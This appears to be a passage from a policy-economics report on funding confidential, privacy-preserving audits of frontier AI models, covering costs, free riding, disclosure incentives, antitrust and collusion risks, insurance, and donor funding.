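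General software, standards, training courses and contract templates cost less per use as more organisations share them. Expert review and delay recur with each audit, though experience may shorten both. Each proof takes the same amount of computing however many people buy proofs, but a larger market would give engineers more reason to make proofs faster.

### How high are the upfront costs?

The upfront costs of a basic double-blind test of a model's outputs are probably not very high. Suitable chips are on sale, a good configuration adds only a few per cent to computing costs, and much of the software is open, including PySyft and the code for Solberg's and Song's proof systems. A new user still has to pay lawyers, engineers and question writers, but the cost is closer to that of a demanding consulting project than to that of building a new industry. The evidence is limited, however, because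 the 2024 trial used public stand-ins and the 2026 tests left some important code uninspected.

AI-assisted auditing, as in Rowstron's prototype, could reduce staff time. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that a company can't share directly. But someone must first test whether such an auditor makes false accusations or overlooks planted evidence. The buyer would therefore pay more at the start and less for each audit, but would have to repeat some of the testing whenever the AI model changed.

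Forethought's claim is much stronger for monitoring that must withstand someone determined to cheat. The methods for audits at the top two assurance levels are still unproven, so no supplier can quote a firm price for one, and whoever pays for the research may get nothing usable. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying treaties is also the least mature, and work on it would have to begin years before the first inspection. Forethought's examples of confidential monitoring fall between these cases. Two companies with a contract may accept an enclave from a manufacturer they both trust, but Forethought also wants protection against falsified records, which could bring back much of the cost.

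## Who benefits, and how much of the benefit can the payer keep?

A company weighs the upfront cost against *b*, the part of the total benefit *B* that it can keep. The gap between *b* and *B* depends on whether the benefit comes from shared tools, the results of particular audits or the prevention of accidents.

### Tools, results and fewer accidents

Enclave software, test suites and contract templates are close to public goods if their builders publish them, but a builder can instead keep the code secret and sell licences. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that markets systematically supply too little of such things because parties that don't pay also benefit. They are particularly concerned about records of rare failures, which they think have strong features of a natural monopoly (a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply). A company that owns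 such records has a reason to guard them, and its rivals may then repeat mistakes it has already found. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure the shortfall.

A particular audit result is worth most to the developer it describes. The developer can win business by showing a confidential result to one customer at a time, but once it publishes the result, it can no longer choose who sees it. A developer that controls publication will prefer to release good results and hide bad ones, so the public may learn least about the models that most need attention.

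Fewer accidents are an external benefit, meaning one that reaches people outside the deal. Suppose an audit cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, an expected saving of $10 million. If the developer would have to compensate victims for only a tenth of the harm, it keeps $1 million of that saving, and the other $9 million goes to people who don't pay for the audit. A developer liable for all the harm would keep the whole saving.

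### Who gains what

| Beneficiary | Main gain | How much it can keep or charge for |
|---|---|---|
| Audited developer | Earlier discovery of faults, and evidence for customers and courts | Most of it |
| Rival developers | Reusable tools, shared lessons and a lower risk of an industry-wide scandal | Most of it, often without paying |
| Evaluators | Better access, and test questions that stay secret for longer | Fees and experience |
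| Business customers | Less checking of their own, and fewer failures | Most of it, and the developer can recover some through its prices |
| Insurers | Better information about risk | An advantage over other insurers, until the information becomes public |
| Regulators | Credible evidence of compliance | Little, since the gain goes to the public |
| Other states | Safer imports, and evidence that rivals are keeping agreements | Some, if they can bargain for access |
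| People who never use the product | A lower risk of harm | All of it, but nobody can charge them |

The audited developer usually has the strongest private reason to pay. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to reveal problems before they become costly incidents, and to help developers win contracts and defend themselves in court. Audits could also reduce adverse selection, in which careless developers make the same safety claims as careful ones, spend less, and undercut them because customers can't tell the difference.

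Some of the developer's gain comes at its rivals' expense. If an audit moves a $5 million contract from one developer to another, the winner benefits, but society benefits only to the extent that the customer gets a better or safer product. A company may therefore pay for an audit that adds little to *B*, and may also refuse to pay for one that adds a lot.

A developer's rivals can also gain from its audits. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors who work with several developers can spread good practices between them. An accident at one company can also harm the rest of its industry. The 2008 milk scandal in China produced distrust that spread across companies and could last for years, and the Three Mile Island accident set back the nuclear industry. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) likewise argues that AI companies might rightly fear a disaster wherever it happened and whoever caused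 it. Each developer therefore has some reason to want its rivals audited, but would prefer the rivals to pay.

A trusted audit can spare business customers a lot of duplicated work. If 200 customers would each spend $30,000 examining the same model, one audit that satisfied them all could save up to $6 million. Harack expects privacy tools to let customers confirm which model is answering them and that the provider isn't copying their data. A provider can charge for these assurances fairly easily because they apply to a particular customer's account.

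Harack thinks a single verification system could show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which would reduce developers' compliance costs. States that import AI services could get proof that a service cannot retain their data. Great powers could verify that a rival was not using its civilian computers for military work. If this verification helped prevent a war, the benefit would be very large, but much of it would go to countries that had no part in the agreement.

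### When beneficiaries could pay together

In this illustrative example, a confidential audit system costs $10 million, including running costs. The middle column shows the distribution of its benefits, and the last column halves the developers' gains.

| Beneficiary | Benefit in $ million | Benefit if developers gain half as much |
|---|---|---|
| One large developer | 4 | 2 |
| Five other developers | 10 (2 each) | 5 (1 each) |
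| Evaluators and insurers | 6 | 6 |
| The public | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 23 |

In the first case, the system is worth three times its cost, but no single party would buy it. The large developer would spend $10 million to gain $4 million. The public's $10 million benefit, if spread over 100 million people, comes to 10 cents each, so nobody has much reason to organise a collection.

Together, however, the six developers gain $14 million, enough to pay the whole bill. If they shared the cost in proportion to their gains, the large developer would pay about $2.86 million and each of the others about $1.43 million. The large developer would keep about $1.14 million of its gain, and each of the others about $570,000.

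Free riding makes this difficult. If one of the smaller developers refuses to pay and the others go ahead, it gains $2 million instead of $570,000. The remaining five can still afford the system because they gain $12 million between them. If a second smaller developer drops out, the other four only break even, and a third refusal would end the project.

The developers could sign a contract that takes effect only if all six join. Refusing to pay would then mean losing the system, so each would have a reason to sign, although one might still hold out for a smaller share of the cost. They could instead deny access to anyone who hadn't paid. They can withhold software this way, but not the benefit of a lower risk of accidents. If another user costs almost nothing to serve, shutting out a developer that would gain $2 million also wastes most of that benefit.

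In the second case, the six developers together gain only $7 million, which would not cover the system's $10 million cost even if they cooperated perfectly. Society would still gain $23 million from that spending. Evaluators and insurers could cover the missing $3 million with half of their own gain. If they did not contribute, $3 million of public money would be enough.

Widely spread benefits therefore do not prove by themselves that a project needs public money. The earlier condition, *b* < *F* + *cn* < *B*, shows only that no payer will fund the project alone. To find out whether private funding can work, one has to add up the gains of all the parties that could realistically make a deal and compare the total with the project's cost. Six large companies might reach such a deal, while thousands of small customers probably could not. Even six companies may struggle, because each has a reason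 to understate its gain to pay less.

### Evidence on the size of the benefits

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the monetary value that confidential auditing adds to ordinary auditing, so the figures in the example could be far too high or far too low.

There is some evidence that outside tests change what developers do. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This doesn't show how much harm the problems would have caused, or whether the developers would have found them anyway. The tests also took place before the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model, so they can't show what that kind of privacy adds.

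The better evidence of demand comes from older industries. Brundage and colleagues note that companies pay testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories for voluntary certification when buyers avoid uncertified products. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry supported federal safety rules because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their full commercial potential without them. Companies evidently can value public trust enough to accept the cost of scrutiny, but we can't infer from these examples what an AI developer would pay for a confidential audit.

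Avoided losses are even harder to measure, since nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. An audit can also do harm by creating false confidence. If customers trust a weak audit and use a model more freely as a result, the benefit could be negative. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and both collapsed in accounting scandals.

Pilots could provide better evidence quite cheaply if participants recorded which faults the evaluators found only because of the extra access, and whether the developer fixed them. These records would show whether the privacy tool helped evaluators find anything new, though not how much money an avoided accident would have saved.

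### Effects on small developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If every developer had to spend $2 million a year on audits, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue, while one with sales of $20 million would spend 10 per cent. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised auditing of AI services, acknowledges that audit costs may speed up consolidation around providers that can afford them and so reduce competition. It also suggests that open-source models could benefit from auditing by a wider community. It does not estimate the size of either effect.

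Large developers may also gain from having started earlier. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of checking a piece of work on an online platform as

(*w* × *t*) / (*S* × *χ*(*K*))

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes to learn how the work turned out, and *S* is the level of expertise. *K* is the platform's accumulated record of past checks, and *χ* rises as that record grows. If a long record doubles *χ*, checking costs half as much. An established company can therefore keep its customers' trust more cheaply than a newcomer with no record. The same could happen in AI auditing if one developer or auditor keeps a private library of past failures.

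Early users can also shape the standard. Google ran the 2026 double-blind test in its own cloud and used its own services to verify the attestation. If this kind of arrangement became the norm, a developer without a cloud business would have to rent cloud services, perhaps from a competitor. A large developer might also welcome an expensive standard if it expected the cost to keep rivals out.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which restricts anticompetitive agreements, so that developers could coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether this would strengthen the largest players, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission,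 as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". They were objecting to a waiver, which a shared audit tool doesn't necessarily need.

Good design could reverse some of these effects. Open software and standard contracts would save small developers much of the setup cost, and an audit that several regulators accepted would save them repeated fees. Catalini and colleagues recommend public test data and compatible audit formats so that everyone can learn from past failures. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to developers whose models are no more than a year behind the state of the art, which would exempt most small companies but not one with a leading model.

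### The risk of collusion

Confidential monitoring can help companies keep harmful agreements as well as useful ones. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices, and that AI companies might collude against everyone else's interests. Cartels are unstable because members agree to keep prices high, but each can profit by secretly undercutting the others. A confidential monitor could make cheating much riskier by checking every member's sales without revealing their customer lists to one another.

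*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a research review, reports a similar argument by Schrepel about smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically. Such a contract could record any sale that broke the agreed price and punish the seller, and no cartel member could change the terms afterwards. The review classifies the argument as informal reasoning, so it shows how a cartel might work but not that one exists.

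Collusion could also defeat the checks. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) considers a customer who sends the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The companies could use a secret smart contract to commit themselves to the same false answer. As a defence, the paper proposes another contract, under which each company pays a deposit and faces fines for cheating, so that honesty is more profitable. This works because the customer can set the terms, whereas people who overpay because of a cartel can't demand a deposit from its members.

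A harmful use can make a tool easier to fund. In the example where the six developers gained only $7 million, suppose the system also helped them raise prices and take an extra $5 million from their customers. Their joint gain would be $12 million, so they would be willing to pay the $10 million bill. The extra $5 million would be a transfer from customers, not a gain to society. Buyers' willingness to pay for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it is socially valuable, unless one also knows what they want it for.

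Companies can also collude over safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after their joint work on emissions technology led them to agree not to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed the audited minimum, and a common audit would make it easy to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement.

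American courts may soon have to consider how far AI developers can cooperate. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that existing law protects such agreements.

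### Proposed safeguards

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent warned that industry groups have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover an agreement to slow AI development.

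The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies share. In a 2014 policy statement, the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq suggests that reports of model vulnerabilities could fit this pattern, but places discussions of release dates, capabilities and training investment closer to the legal limit. It recommends that companies define a joint project narrowly, restrict exchanges of commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether the project excludes others.

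Recent antitrust cases about pricing software suggest how to design a monitor. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts focused on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. The law firm concludes that a claim can proceed if it did, but that no antitrust theory holds if the software used each client's data independently. By that reasoning, a monitor that checks each developer separately against a published safety rule looks much safer legally than one that combines several developers' prices or release plans. Courts have yet to settle how the distinction applies to safety audits. Running the monitor in an enclave wouldn't necessarily help, since information can influence competitors' decisions even if no human sees it.

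Another safeguard is to share control over which questions may be asked. Trask and colleagues suggest giving part of the control over an information flow to outside groups that are unlikely to collude against the people it affects, and enforcing the arrangement with cryptography. In their example of household energy meter data, consumer or privacy groups could have a say in what the energy company may compute. For AI audits, a consumer body or competition authority could hold one of the cryptographic keys, so that developers couldn't add a question about prices without its consent. The list of permitted questions could also be public even when the answers are confidential.

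These controls would add some cost and delay, and would bind only companies that used the official system. Much of the underlying software is open, so a cartel could build a private version without the extra key. Competition authorities would then have to find it by ordinary means, such as informants and searches of company records.

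## What would companies and their customers pay for on their own?

Business customers, investors and insurers have reasons to want independent evidence about an AI model, and developers have reasons to supply it. If those reasons are strong enough, a developer can recover the cost of a confidential audit through extra sales or lower insurance premiums, without money from donors or governments.

### What buyers, investors and developers want

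*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to business adoption. It describes four ways for private money to reward careful developers: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. It also cites a forecast that the market for reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030, but that market includes far more than confidential audits.

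They calculate what a risky investment is worth to a cautious buyer as

RAV = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value and *E*(*X*) is the average return the buyer expects. The standard deviation, *σ*(*X*), measures how far returns typically differ from that average, and *λ* measures how much the buyer dislikes risk.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example expects to gain $10 million from using a model, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and has a *λ* of 0.5. The model is then worth $6 million to it. If an audit halved the standard deviation, the model would be worth $8 million, so the bank would pay up to $2 million for the audit. With a *λ* of 0.1, it would pay only up to $400,000. Tomei and colleagues think *λ* is low during periods of hype, so demand for audits may be weakest when companies are adopting AI fastest.

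Customers can also get reassurance without an audit. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI providers have tried to keep up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. This shows that customers value protection and that developers will bear some cost to provide it. But a developer can offer an indemnity without an enclave or evaluator, and a customer who trusts the developer to pay may not ask for anything more.

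Legal uncertainty gives customers another reason to want audits. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, so a court may later find a customer negligent. A customer that relied on a recognised audit would have evidence that it had acted responsibly.

Investors face a similar problem. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, expects some of them to demand audits before putting large sums into AI companies. If a developer sold shares to the public without hiring auditors, and an accident later caused its share price to fall, shareholders might sue. AVERI exists to promote auditing, so Brundage is predicting demand that he hopes to create.

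Developers want test scores that people believe. Isaac and colleagues compare a model that has already processed the test questions to a student who saw the exam in advance. Google could use a double-blind score to show customers that its model hadn't seen the questions before the test.

This incentive doesn't apply equally to every developer. Trask and colleagues' technical report on the Gemini test cites research showing that leaked questions inflate scores, and inflate them more for larger models. A developer with an inflated score would lose by switching to a cleaner test, so it has a reason to switch only if customers already distrust ordinary scores.

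### Confidential computing that companies already buy

Much of the technology for confidential audits already has buyers who want it for other purposes. Irregular, an AI security company, wrote a white paper with Anthropic on running AI models for customers inside secure enclaves, an approach called confidential computing. An enclave can hide both the developer's weights and the customer's data from the cloud company that hosts the model.

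Developers have a strong reason to protect model weights even without audits. According to Irregular, a RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote defines five levels of security for AI models. The top two are meant to withstand highly skilled attackers, including states. For models that need that protection, the report strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available.

Technology companies are also using enclaves to protect consumers' data. Google Cloud says it hosts part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing AI requests from its devices. The service combines enclave features from Intel and NVIDIA with Google's security chip and open-source software.

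Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed it with ten consultants over 100 person-days, 15 of which went into a public summary. At an assumed $5,000 per person-day, the review would cost $500,000, presumably paid by Google. The review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform and the phone apps that use the system.

Oversight can reuse a lot of this investment. The illustrative audit system costs $6 million to set up and $50,000 for each use. If commercial customers had already paid for $4 million of the setup, audits would have to cover only the other $2 million. With 50 uses, the average cost per use would fall from $170,000 to $90,000.

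But the remaining part is specific to oversight. A typical business customer mainly wants to keep its data from the cloud company and from thieves. An evaluator also has to hide its questions from the developer, agree with the developer on the code to run, and limit what each side can learn from the results. Deeper audits also need tools for studying the model's internal calculations. Few ordinary customers need these features, so a cloud company has little reason to build them for its main market.

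### When silence looks bad

A market could spread audits even if most developers would rather avoid them. Suppose customers cannot see how safe a product is, but each seller knows how safe its own product is and can prove it at no cost. Before anyone offers proof, customers pay every seller a price based on average safety. Sellers with safer than average products can earn more by proving it, so they do. The average safety among sellers who haven't offered proof then falls, which gives the safest of them a reason to offer it too. This continues until only the least safe seller has nothing to gain from offering proof.

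The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in separate papers in 1981. If it applied fully to AI, a few careful developers could start a process that pushed nearly all the others into audits, even if no law required them.

Proof usually costs money, though, and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 showed that this cost stops the process partway. To see where it stops, let *x* be a developer's quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers pay a developer *V* × *x* if they know its quality, and proving quality costs *k*.

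Suppose that developers above some threshold *x*\* prove their quality and the rest stay silent. The silent developers have an average quality of *x*\*/2, so customers pay each of them *Vx*\*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

*Vx*\* − *k* = *Vx*\*/2

Solving this gives

*x*\* = 2*k*/*V*

If *V* is $100 million and *k* is $20 million, the threshold is 0.4. The best 60 per cent of developers prove their quality, and customers pay each of the others $20 million. A developer at the threshold would earn $40 million with proof but spend $20 million on it, leaving the same $20 million it would get without proof. If *k* falls to $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.1 and 90 per cent of developers prove their quality. If *k* rises to half of *V*, no developer proves its quality.

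*V* covers only the revenue that depends on the hidden quality. If customers choose a model mainly for its price and abilities, safety may affect only a tenth of a $100 million market, so *V* would be $10 million. Frequent updates also reduce *V*, because each proof supports sales of only one version.

| Situation | *V* in $ million | *k* in $ million | Threshold *x*\* | Share of developers that prove quality |
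|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive proof | 100 | 20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Cheaper proof | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Cheaper proof, needed again every quarter | 25 | 5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Cheaper proof, but safety affects a tenth of revenue | 10 | 5 | 1 | None |
| Same revenue, and each developer builds its own audit system | 10 | 6.05 | Above 1 | None |
| Same revenue, and 200 uses share one system | 10 | 0.08 | 0.016 | About 98% |

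The last two rows use the costs from the illustrative audit system. They suggest that if somebody else pays the setup cost, or enough users share it, ordinary competition might lead developers to pay for much of the rest. The same market could produce no audits if each developer had to finance its own system.

### Why the disclosure argument is weaker for AI

In the model, every developer can obtain proof if it wants to, so customers can treat silence as a bad sign. But a real developer may be silent because no qualified evaluator is available or because the privacy tool cannot yet handle its AI system. By late 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the only proprietary model with a published double-blind test, so customers could infer almost nothing from another developer's lack of one.

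This can stop the process even when proof is free. Suppose that half of all developers cannot get an audit and that customers can't tell which ones. Let *t* be the quality above which developers that can get an audit choose to have one. The average quality of all silent developers is then

(½ × ½ + ½ × *t* × *t*/2) / (½ + ½ × *t*)

At the threshold, a developer's quality equals this average. Solving for *t* gives √2 − 1, or about 0.41. About 41 per cent of the developers that could prove their quality for free would therefore stay silent, because customers would assume they were better than they are.

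The model also assumes that a developer knows its own quality, but Brundage and colleagues think developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. A developer may have to pay for an audit before it learns whether the result will help it. If it can keep a bad result private, customers can't distinguish a system that failed from one that nobody tested.

In practice, an audit doesn't produce a single number that everyone understands. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors have no criteria for frontier AI that are both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. When developers publish accounts of outside tests, they often omit the methods and sometimes don't name the evaluator. A customer who can't compare two audits is unlikely to pay much more for the better one.

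Even where the argument works, much of the spending may only win business from rivals. If proof costs $20 million, 60 per cent of developers buy it, so the industry spends an average of $12 million per developer.

### Where market pressure runs out

Brundage and colleagues support private auditing but don't expect markets to make it universal. They note that some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not focus on business customers or even on releasing products. For a company without customers, *V* is close to zero, although its investors may still want reassurance.

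A developer may also gain by skimping on oversight. If a careful company spends $5 million on an audit and waits for the result, a rival that skips the audit can put the same money and time into launching first. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers take part in auditing, the responsible ones could be at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. They also doubt that market discipline will be strong in a young industry where profits may be years away.

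The most serious limit is that buyers don't pay for an audit's benefits to other people. The bank has little reason to care whether a criminal with a different account can use the same model to attack a hospital. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society's interests. In their formula, *E*(*X*) covers only the buyer's own expected returns unless someone deliberately includes harm to others in the calculation.

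Auditors may not offer the most useful audits even if a customer wants them. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers, yet could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees. For instance, a developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price. Auditors might then reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, or charge much more to examine them.

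### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurance can turn better safety into an immediate saving. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas responded to rising premiums with improvements such as new roofs, which helped them negotiate lower rates. Cyber insurers also reward good security, and may refuse to cover companies whose security is too weak. An AI insurer could offer a discount to customers who use audited models.

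Suppose a policy pays $50 million if a company's AI system fails, and an audit cuts the annual chance of failure from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected annual claims would fall from $1 million to $500,000, so the insurer could reduce the premium by up to $500,000. If 20 companies with such policies used the same model, one audit could save them up to $10 million a year between them. The developer could capture some of these savings by charging more for the audited model.

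But the same fault might affect all 20 companies. The insurer could then owe them $1 billion at once, unlike an insurer whose customers' losses happen independently. Tomei and colleagues warn that shared AI models could cause failures to spread across industries. They also think that opaque models and unsettled liability law make AI risks hard to assess. The insurer also has no direct financial reason to reduce harm beyond the policy limit.

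Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving towards excluding AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell cover designed for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, wrote optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, has proposed a standard that would help insurers distinguish audited models from unaudited ones.

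Insurance exclusions could increase demand for audits, because a company that has to bear its own losses has more reason to choose a safer model. This works only if the company knows it is uninsured. Brundage and colleagues say that exclusions often need government approval and that powerful insurers may delay the decision, so they want governments to settle the question quickly. They expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI and less suited to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

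### Who has paid so far

Donors have paid for much of the software behind the double-blind tests. In September 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropy since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $6 million grant to OpenMined, according to Good Ventures' *OpenMined — Software for AI Audits*. The grant was for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, also records a later grant of $10,943,400 over two years for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate frontier models.

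Open Philanthropy had also recommended $28,320 for OpenMined's research on privacy technology and AI safety. The three grants add up to about $17 million. OpenMined's early supporters also included Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, so some technology companies helped pay for the groundwork. Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* records a grant that covered core operating costs for two years.

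A basic double-blind test costs little to run today partly because donors have already covered much of the cost of developing PySyft, which new users can download without paying for that work. The $17 million in grants also supported work with uses beyond double-blind tests, so it is only a rough guide to the upfront cost, but it is better evidence of that cost than the price a new user faces.

AVERI depends on donors too. Kahn reports that by January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That target is about $464,000 per staff member per year, including all other costs. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, the non-profit Fathom, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

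The AI Underwriting Company also donated to AVERI, a think tank. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer saw audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it was writing. The donation is a small sign of commercial demand, since an insurer was willing to help develop a service it might later use, but the insurer did not buy an audit.

| Recipient or project | Who paid or contributed | Contribution |
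|---|---|---|
| OpenMined's general work | Sloan Foundation | Core operating costs for two years |
| OpenMined's research on privacy and AI safety | Open Philanthropy | $28,320 |
| OpenMined's audit software | Open Philanthropy | $6 million |
| OpenMined's work on enclave evaluations | Open Philanthropy | $10.9 million over two years |
| AVERI | Philanthropists, investors, an insurer and AI company employees | $7.5 million by January 2026 |
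| 2024 enclave trial | Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined | Staff time and servers |
| 2026 double-blind tests | Google, AVERI, Singapore's institute, MLCommons and OpenMined | Staff time, the model, computing, questions and software |

The participants in the 2026 tests contributed a lot that doesn't appear in any grant. Google provided the model, and its security, legal and engineering staff worked on the unfamiliar system, according to OpenMined. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. In the report's procedure, one side launches the enclave and pays for it. The report gives no price, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) refers to "Google's enclave", so Google probably paid for the enclave too.

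MLCommons supplied AVERI's questions and had developed the definitions of harmful answers in working groups that included AVERI. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and many universities among the organisations whose people have collaborated on its work on AI risk. Rival companies were evidently willing to share some of the work of designing tests, perhaps because each could use the results.

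Leading developers have also paid into a common fund, the AI Safety Fund, which they set up with philanthropists in late 2023. It has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and one of its aims is to support independent, standardised evaluations. In one round, researchers submitted more than 100 proposals, far more than the fund could support. But the fund covers AI safety research generally, so it is weak evidence of demand for confidential audits.

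Cryptographic alternatives have also attracted donations. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $615,000 for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to work on zero-knowledge proofs for secure AI audits. Private investors put much more, $20 million, into the seed round of the start-up Attestable. Investors may therefore be willing to finance the same kind of technology when they expect a wider market for it than audits.

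### Whether any voluntary arrangement supports itself

An arrangement supports itself if its users pay enough to cover its full cost, including a share of the original development. Commercial confidential computing may well meet this test, since companies sell it to customers who want to protect their own data. It also needs less help from philanthropists than any other part of the technology.

None of the confidential audit projects described here has met the test. OpenMined says that institutional grants and donations from its community fund its work, and it asks readers who want secure evaluation as public infrastructure to contribute. Singapore's institute is a government body. AVERI told Kahn in January 2026 that it was not interested in conducting audits itself and expected accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to enter the business. It then took part in the Gemini test as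 a research pilot.

Ordinary outside assessments are closer to a market, because some for-profit evaluators exist. But Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and only a few developers participate. The pledges to host embedded evaluators could create more paid work, though the pledges date only from September 2026.

People who want to build a larger market also think demand is still weak. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop in Paris in February 2026, where panellists said industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough, largely because the services lacked visibility. They also said venture capitalists were hesitant to invest before the market had shown it could grow. Fathom wants governments to license private verifiers, so it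 has a reason to emphasise the failings of a purely voluntary market. But it also has a reason to exaggerate potential demand, so the panellists' account of current demand is fairly credible.

No service supported itself in 2026, but one might later, because the first test of a proprietary model was announced only in August. Early customers might pay much more once they have seen the method work. But if a supplier had borrowed the $17 million that OpenMined received and earned $50,000 above running costs on each test, it would have needed about 340 tests to repay the loan, even without interest.

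## Who could pay instead, and how does the payer affect the result?

Customers do not yet pay enough to support confidential audits, so someone else has to cover the gap. When developers pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, they left open how the evaluators would be funded, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Who pays also affects the findings, because an auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to please whoever provides it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators already face a power imbalance and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

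This is a rough comparison of five possible payers:

| Who pays | What the money suits best | How stable it is | Whom the auditor depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Single audits of its own models | Fairly stable while customers or the law demand audits | The company it is judging |
| An industry pool or levy | Shared tools, accreditation and repeated audits | A voluntary pool can lose members; a levy lasts as long as the law behind it | Whoever runs the fund |
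| Government | Public-interest tests, including the most sensitive | Exposed to elections and budget cuts | Ministers and officials |
| Philanthropy | Early research, and tests that nobody would buy | Usually secure for a few years at a time | A small number of large donors |
| A consortium of users | Shared tools, and tests for faults that hurt users | Depends on the largest members staying | The largest members |

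A developer could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. Conversely, if an industry pool paid but let each developer pick its own auditor, most of the conflict of interest would remain.

### When the audited company pays

The auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, is common because the company has the money, wants the result and can start without waiting for a grant or a law. But it has little reason to fund shared tools that also help its rivals, or tests for harms that do not affect its customers.

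A strict auditor may lose its client. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government certification, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away, while a strict agency lost business at once. Fines can also be small, as when the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined only $745,000. An auditor that earned $2 million a year from a developer would lose more than that if it went five months without the contract.

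Several recent bills and laws would give official status to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to certify AI developers or systems. Developers would typically select and pay the IVO that certifies them. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, calls this arrangement a key design flaw.

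Defenders reply that the government would still control the standard. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes "regulatory markets", an idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers and bring expertise that public agencies may lack. Leniency towards one client would be risky, because a private regulator that let unsafe systems through could lose its licence and therefore all its clients.

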